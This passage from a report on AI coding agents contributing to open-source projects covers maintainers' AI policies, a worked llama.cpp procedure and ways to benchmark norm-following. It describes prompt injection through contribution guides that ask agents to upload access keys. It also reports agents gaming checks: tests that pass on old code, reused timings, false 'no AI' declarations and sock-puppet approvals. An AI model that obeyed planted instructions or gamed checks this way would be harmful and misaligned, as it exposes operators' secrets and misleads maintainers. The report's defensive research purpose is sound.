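Attackers could exploit an agent that takes projects' rules seriously. For example, an attacker could write in a contribution guide that contributors must "verify their environment" by uploading their access keys to a website. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) reports that coding agents obey instructions planted in tool output more often than the official ranking of instruction sources allows.

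A workable test is that a repository file may limit what the agent sends to that project and require steps that prepare the contribution, such as running tests. It can't give the agent a new task, wider access, or a reason to touch secrets or other projects. The operator loses one contribution if the agent obeys a fake ban, but could lose their accounts if it obeys a fake verification step.

Some instructions fail this test even though their purpose is legitimate. In llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md*, the maintainers tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to update their own memory or configuration to exclude the project. The agent should stop, because that instruction only limits what it does. But rewriting its own configuration on a stranger's instructions is a dangerous habit. The agent should pass that request to its operator, who can add llama.cpp to a list of excluded projects that the harness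 enforces.

Maintainers may also set traps. In *Tightening AI submission policy?*, Nyall (2026) quotes a developer's second-hand report that Ghostty's author turned the terminal program's agent instruction files into a honeypot for bots. An agent is safer from both attackers and traps if it reports odd instructions to its operator before acting on them.

### Dividing the responsibility

The model has to judge questions such as whether a rule applies to a change or whether an open pull request already covers that change. The harness should handle whatever doesn't need judgment, such as inserting the model's name in a disclosure. Only the operator can say in the disclosure whether anyone read the patch.

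A harness can withhold the credentials for opening pull requests until the operator approves, so the agent can keep its patch without any maintainer having to see it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives similar security advice, that application code should check every tool call against the user's authorisation. Yang and colleagues conclude that no check inside the harness can make an agent give up finished work, but their experiment supports this only for feedback messages. Withholding credentials protects a project only from contributors who run such a harness, so a project that wants to enforce its ban still needs its own block.

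Projects can also make it less work to refuse a contribution. *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* proposes that a maintainer respond to a pull request that breaks the policy by pasting a standard reply, adding the label "extractive" and not engaging further. In the reply, the maintainer asks for additional justification. An agent could generate pages of justification in seconds, so it should pass the request to its operator. Yang and colleagues suggest handling missing disclosures and tests with a bot that reads the change and replies once. According to Scientific Python, the package manager Homebrew limits each contributor to one open AI-assisted pull request.

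### The procedure applied to llama.cpp

Suppose a developer uses llama.cpp's server at work and finds that it crashes when a request contains an empty list of stop words. The developer asks Claude Code to fix the crash and open a pull request. The rules below come from the June 2026 version of AGENTS.md and the spring 2026 version of the contribution guide.

1. Find the rules. llama.cpp's *CLAUDE.md* is a single line that sends the agent to AGENTS.md, which links to the contribution guide, the pull request template and the server's documentation. The agent has to fetch the current versions. In an earlier 2026 version of llama.cpp's *AGENTS.md*, the maintainers told agents to direct users to resources and encourage them to find solutions themselves. The June text lets AI write code under some conditions.

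2. Decide whether the project allows it. If the agent were working without oversight, the answer would be no, and stopping would be the successful result. With the developer present, the documents conflict. AGENTS.md permits AI to write code once the contributor has designed the solution, but its opening lines require that a human write most of the code. The contribution guide adds that code which AI wrote first and a person then edited still counts as AI-generated. On the strict reading, the agent can find the faulty line and explain it, and the developer writes the fix. The maintainers also ask agents to check that the user understands the problem, so the agent should ask the developer what they think causes the crash before explaining it.

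3. Check that the change is wanted. AGENTS.md lists searches of issues and pull requests among the commands an agent may run. The maintainers may close a pull request if it duplicates another or if somebody else already has the issue. In either case the agent reports what it found and the work ends there.

4. Scope it. The guide calls for a separate pull request for each fix and discourages new dependencies. The June text also rules out code comments that restate the code or refer to the user's request. If the agent notices another crash nearby, it tells the developer and leaves that code alone.

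5. Verify it. The guide requires contributors to run the full set of automated checks on their own machine, and to confirm that the change hasn't harmed speed or perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text). The agent can run all of these. A further test needs two different hardware backends, but it applies only to changes in ggml, the mathematics library underneath, so this fix doesn't trigger it.

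6. Disclose truthfully. In early 2026, llama.cpp's *pull_request_template.md* only told contributors to read the guide, but AGENTS.md now refers them to the template for disclosure. The guide asks how they used AI. The developer might write, "Claude Code found the faulty line and ran the tests. I wrote the fix." The harness should leave out its usual "Co-authored-by" trailer, which the maintainers forbid.

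7. Hand over reserved steps. The maintainers forbid agents to write pull request descriptions or commit messages, although their own examples include an acceptable AI-written commit with an "Assisted-by" line. The example calls letting the user write the commit "BEST", so the agent does that. If the developer asks it to open the pull request, AGENTS.md requires it to pause until the developer acknowledges that automated submissions can lead to a ban. The text doesn't make clear whether the agent may then go ahead, so it leaves the submission to the developer.

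8. Respond to review. The developer writes the replies and has to be able to explain the code without AI. The agent can prepare them by running a reviewer's example and showing which lines it passes through, but it doesn't draft the answer.

9. Stop. If the pull request goes stale, the guide recommends updating it to the latest version of the code to get the maintainers' attention. If they refuse it, the developer can keep the fix, because private copies are exempt from the AI rules.

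The agent contributes much less here than it could, which might frustrate a developer who wanted the whole job done. But the maintainers write that they have AI tools too, and that they value contributions for the human understanding and willingness to maintain the work that come with them.

### Nesbitt's rules for artificial contributors

Nesbitt (2026) covers many of the same topics in a partly satirical document that imitates a draft internet standard. It defines an "artificial contributor" as a system that produces contributions, or a human who submits such a system's output without reading it. The definition is useful because it depends on whether anybody read the work, which matters more to a maintainer than who wrote it.

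Many of Nesbitt's rules match the requirements above. An artificial contributor must disclose its involvement accurately, run the project's tests, keep to the stated scope and search for existing work. After a maintainer refuses its contribution, it must not research them or publish material about them. Nesbitt cites the attack on Shambaugh in this rule. The contributor may answer a reviewer with "I don't know", and it must not apologize a third time in the same thread.

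Nesbitt goes further on deception across accounts, saying that an agent must not time its commits to look like a person's working day, approve its own contributions or run other accounts to support them. For approvals, Nesbitt counts agents that share a model or a billing account as one agent. Checking a single trajectory would miss all of this, so the operator's limits need to cover every agent and account the operator runs.

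The document does not require an agent to look for a project's AI policy or to stay away from a project that bans AI. Agents' failures to do these two things were the clearest failures in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Its rate limit of one contribution per repository per hour would also let an agent send the same maintainers 24 a day. It also forbids an agent to disregard a maintainer's earlier instructions "however phrased", which is a joke about attacks that tell models to ignore previous instructions. As a real rule, it would let a hostile maintainer direct the agent.

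Nesbitt's most serious point is that every rule in the document depends on disclosure, and so on the operator's goodwill. The document therefore constrains "precisely the set of contributors who did not need constraining". The same objection applies to the specification above, but the objection doesn't account for careless operators, who would accept a rule if their agent pointed it out. A harness that loaded the rules and held back submission by default would reach those operators, though a dishonest operator could still switch it off.

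## How can norm-following be tested against what maintainers accept?

An operator who sets up an agent to meet these requirements will want to know whether it does. A maintainer will want to know whether meeting them makes the agent's pull requests any more welcome. Researchers have five kinds of measurement to choose from:

| Measure | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic checkers | Whether a run broke a rule that a program can test | Rules that need judgment |
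| Model judges | Whether a change fits a rule that needs interpretation | Errors that the judging models share |
| Criteria from past reviews | Whether a change meets requests like those reviewers have made | Requests nobody has made yet, or that maintainers have since dropped |
| Maintainers' verdicts | Whether a particular maintainer would take the change | How other maintainers would decide |
| Outcomes in real projects | What happened to the change | Whether the change or its author's standing explains the result |

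### Programs and models as judges

A deterministic checker is a program that always gives the same result for the same run. It takes few resources to run, and it can check the agent's trajectory as well as the change it delivers. Dang and colleagues found that 50.3 percent of the violations they counted happened before the agent packaged its final commit, for example in how it ran the tests, so a check of the finished pull request would have missed them.

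However, checkers cover only what a program can recognise, so Dang and colleagues had to leave out rules that were a matter of taste. A checker can also misjudge whether a rule has been followed. For example, one that tests for past-tense commit messages by looking for a first word ending in "-ed" could pass "Embed the icons".

A language model can check rules that no simple program can, such as handling errors the way the project prefers. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) warns that the model's verdicts are sensitive to the criteria it is given and to how the evidence is presented. Its benchmark therefore uses criteria that experts audited before any agent ran.

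Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, had three models vote on whether a patch satisfied a rule, violated it or fell outside it. At least two models agreed in 95.25 percent of cases, but three judges picking verdicts at random would produce a majority 78 percent of the time. Two human experts checked a sample of 318 patches, and the models matched them 80.8 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, a lead of two or three points on such a judge may not reflect a real difference.

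### Criteria from past reviews

Review comments record what maintainers have asked for, including requests that no guide mentions. Two benchmarks turn those comments into tests.

*SWE-Gate* starts from review comments in mature Python projects. A model picks out requests that go beyond fixing the bug. An agent then finds another project where a similar request would make sense, plants a bug there and writes two tests, one for the fix and one for the request. In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of data it can't save. The first test checks that the library now raises an error. The second checks that the error message names the unsupported type, so a patch with a vague message passes only the first test.

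The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 projects. Four models attempted every task once with the reviewer's request in view and once without it, which makes 1,212 attempts under each condition:

| | Request withheld | Request given |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that fixed the bug | about 706 | 644 |
| Patches that fixed the bug and met the request | 360 | 423 |
| Share of working patches that met the request | 51% | 66% |

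Even when agents could read the request, 221 of their 644 working patches didn't meet it. Giving agents the request helped them meet it, but they also fixed fewer bugs, perhaps because they had more to satisfy at once. Because agents attempted each task only once, some of that decline could be chance.

*SWE-Gate* covers only some of the norms that matter to a contributing agent. Its filters remove requests that concern only documentation, tests, naming, formatting or workflow, so it has no changelog rules. The requests also didn't come from the target project's maintainers, and one project's rules seldom match another's. The benchmark therefore shows whether an agent can meet a reviewer's demand, but not whether it knows the target project's norms.

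Yu and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, keeps each rule in the project it came from. It links 495 issues in six projects to 1,787 design rules from review discussions and specifies when each rule applies. In one Django case, developers merged a patch that removed duplicate results using `distinct()`, then reverted it because it failed with PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until they settled on another method. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()`, and its patch passed every test.

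On issues from Django and SymPy, agents passed the tests 70 to 77 percent of the time, but met every applicable design rule only 33 to 43 percent of the time. On harder issues from the other four projects, the best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the tests 42.7 percent of the time and met every applicable rule 50.2 percent of the time. When the researchers supplied the rules and asked the agent to revise its patches, the share that broke a rule fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent. Revising also broke some working patches, and only GPT-5 passed more tests afterwards.

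Yu and colleagues also conclude that passing the tests is almost no indication that a patch follows the design rules. This conclusion has weaker statistical support than they suggest. They write that their calculation leaves out patches to which no rule applied, but their published results can be reproduced only by counting those patches as violations. For some agents, such patches make up more than a fifth of the total.

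Maintainers might still accept a patch that violates a rule in SWE-SHIELD, because Yu and colleagues found that some patches developers had approved break the rules too. Some rules come from the review of the pull request that originally fixed the issue. Nobody could have read those rules before writing a first version, so a human newcomer would have learned them during the review.

### Asking the maintainers

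According to The Decoder, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four developers who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written contributions. The developers would have refused roughly half of those that passed a benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. LeadDev reports that the share they would have refused ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

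The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise the patch after a reviewer's comments. For that reason METR doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, also grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. One reason not to rely on tests instead is that they can reject good work. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict because they were written to validate one specific change. A study that shows maintainers only the patches that passed will miss acceptable ones that failed.

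Maintainers' verdicts are the most direct evidence of what maintainers accept, but a maintainer who approves a patch for a study doesn't have to look after it for years. Benchmarks built from issues that a project has already fixed also don't test whether the project wanted the change.

### Why merge rate is a poor measure

Merge rates cost nothing to collect, since every public pull request has a recorded outcome. But the outcome depends heavily on where the agent sends its work. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 pull requests in which six agents tried to make software faster. Projects merged 57 percent of those that had closed. The rate rose with the number of pull requests from the same agent that the project had merged before:

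| The agent's record in the project | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Project had never seen the agent | 37% |
| Project had seen it but merged nothing | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Qi and colleagues found no link between whether a fix included tests and whether it was merged. They did find that deletions of old code made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26 percent) than in refused ones (15 percent). An agent could still raise its merge rate substantially, without improving its work, by submitting only to projects that already merge agents' pull requests.

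Two pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building agents, come close to a natural experiment. The coding agent Devin opened the first, which deleted two lines of code. The pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and its author merged it seven minutes later.

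Merge rates also count pull requests that people merged themselves. In five projects that Qi and colleagues studied more closely, 80 percent of human pull requests and 41 percent of agent ones were merged. When they counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 35 percent for humans and 39 percent for agents.

A merge also doesn't show that the change works. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save some results for reuse, but the code never stores a value it needs for the comparison, so the library still recomputes them. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes and found that 18 delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of their claims, and 9 produced no significant gain or made the software slower. They chose fixes that were easy to run in isolation, so the share of failures may be lower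 among merged fixes in general.

### Four scores for the same two agents

Even with reliable verdicts on every rule, the choice of score can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each receive ten tasks. Nine are in projects that accept AI contributions, where ten rules apply to each contribution. The tenth is in a project that bans them.

Agent A follows every rule in the first nine projects, then submits to the tenth and breaks the ban and two other rules. Agent B leaves out a changelog entry in three of the first nine projects but obeys the ban by submitting nothing to the tenth, so the ban is the only rule that applies to it there.

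| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compliance per task | 97% | 97% | Tie |
| All applicable rules, pooled | 97 of 100 (97.0%) | 88 of 91 (96.7%) | A |
| Tasks with no violation | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | A |
| Bans obeyed | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | B |

In the average, the ban counts the same as any other rule. Agent A's pooled score is slightly higher than Agent B's because its unwanted submission added seven rules that it followed. Most maintainers would probably prefer Agent B. They can ask for a missing changelog entry, but the project with the ban has to deal with a pull request it had asked not to receive.

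An all-or-nothing score makes sense when a single mistake spoils the work. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can take on the responsibilities of a senior engineer, scores attempts this way. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria concern something other than working code, and one overstated claim can fail an attempt. The strongest agents pass only about half of their attempts. But all-or-nothing scores fall as more rules apply. An agent that follows each rule 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all of four rules 41 percent of the time and all of ten rules 11 percent.

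Restraint rules therefore need a separate score, with enough cases to support it. An agent would have to obey 59 bans in a row before a tester could say with 95 percent confidence that it breaks fewer than one in twenty. An agent that refused every task would also obey every ban, so the test needs to include similar projects that allow AI contributions.

### Rules satisfied in form only

An agent can satisfy many checks without serving the purpose of the rule behind them. Requiring a test with every fix is meant to ensure that the fault is caught if it returns, but in 17 of the 28 merged fixes where Qi and colleagues could check, the tests also passed on the old code. In rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, Copilot added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and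 still pass. A tester can catch many such cases by running the new test on the old code, where it should fail.

Evidence in the description can be just as uninformative. Qi and colleagues reran one pull request whose description gave timings supposedly from before and after the change, but both came from the same version of the code. The tester needs to repeat the measurement or check the reported timings against the agent's command log.

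Ticked boxes, such as the false "no AI" declarations in Yang and colleagues' experiment, need a different check. To test a box that says a human has read the patch, the tester could pair the agent with an operator who hasn't read it. The agent should leave the box empty and ask the operator.

Politeness is easy to imitate, so a model judge shouldn't give credit for thanks or apologies. It should check whether the agent answered the reviewer's question and whether the answer is true. In one case from Qi and colleagues' data, a reviewer asked Copilot what its change would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described." This answer was more useful than politeness because it helped the reviewers decide against the change.

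If developers train agents on a benchmark's checks, the agents will tend to learn whatever passes, even if it doesn't serve the rule's purpose. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping some checks private and having people read a sample of the runs that passed.

### Tests in real projects

For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, Sabău (2026) submitted 90 pull requests to 45 projects. GitHub Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the code, and Sabău reviewed each change before submitting it.

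| Projects | AI use | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| With agent instruction files | Disclosed | 10 of 30 |
| Without them | Disclosed | 18 of 30 |
| Without them | Not disclosed | 17 of 30 |

Disclosure made no detectable difference, but with 30 pull requests per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The lower rate in projects with agent instruction files is also uncertain. Those projects had received about three times as many pull requests on average as those in the second row, so their maintainers may have been busier. Of the 20 unmerged pull requests in the projects with instruction files, 16 had gone 30 days without activity.

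One maintainer closed two of the pull requests after asking about design decisions and getting only new code in reply. Sabău's procedure passed reviewers' comments to the agent, which responded by changing the patch. A test that ended at the first submission would not have revealed this failure to answer reviewers' questions.

Sabău didn't tell maintainers that they were part of a study. Sabău defends this on the grounds that reviewing outsiders' work is a normal part of open source, that the pull requests were genuine attempts to fix low-risk problems, and that not every project requires disclosure of AI use. These points are reasonable, and the checks before submission probably spared maintainers some bad code.

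But these maintainers had agreed to review work for their projects, not to take part in an experiment. The 90 pull requests drew 257 comments and 175 reviews from people, and used up issues that projects had set aside for beginners. Sabău's selection criteria didn't include projects' AI policies, and maintainers closed two of the pull requests under policies against mainly AI-generated work. When AI use was undisclosed, maintainers couldn't consider it in deciding how closely to read the code.

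Researchers should therefore get maintainers' consent before a field test, tell them how many pull requests to expect, and let them withdraw at any time. If the test has to hide which submissions involve AI, maintainers can agree to that in advance and find out afterwards which ones did. Researchers should leave out projects that ban AI and issues meant for beginners, pay for review time where they can, and repair any faults they introduce. Qi and colleagues also include maintainers' consent in their proposed experiment, which would submit the same improvement in two forms to see which one projects accept.

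Asking maintainers for consent can bias the results. Those who volunteer may be friendlier to agents than most, and people who know they are in a study may read more carefully. Researchers should accept this risk and report it, since the alternative is to use strangers' time without permission.

### A test with several rounds of review

Benchmarks for rule compliance mostly stop when the agent delivers its first version. The single feedback message in Yang and colleagues' experiment is the closest they come to a review. A fuller test could work like this:

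1. Recruit maintainers from about 20 projects, pay them, and work in private copies of their code. Before the test, they correct the list of rules and remove any they don't enforce.
2. Choose current issues, and include some where the right result is not to contribute, because the project bans AI, somebody has already fixed the problem, or the maintainers don't want the change. Give the agent a working way to submit, so that holding back is a real choice.
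3. Review the first version. Programs check the exact rules. Maintainers judge the change without knowing who wrote it, with some human newcomers' changes mixed in. They see any disclosure of AI use only after recording a first verdict.
4. Send a second round of comments. One asks for something that appears in no guide, one asks a question that code can't answer, and one contains a mistake. In the "60 minutes" library, a reviewer might wrongly object that the fix changes the result for 3,599 seconds. The agent should run that input and report what it finds, not apologise and rewrite the comparison.
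5. Vary the third round. In some reviews two maintainers disagree, and in others they refuse the change. The agent should ask which version they want in the first case, and in the second it should stop and tell its operator.
6. Give the agent another task in the same project a few weeks later, with whatever notes its harness has saved. Record whether maintainers have to repeat any of their earlier corrections.

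To test the effect of a norm-following harness, researchers should run the same model with and without it and assign tasks to the two versions at random. They should report separately whether the code works, which norms the agent followed, whether it obeyed restraint rules, and whether maintainers would merge the result. They should also record the minutes maintainers spend on each change, because an agent that gets every change accepted after six rounds of correction may still take more of a project's time than it saves.
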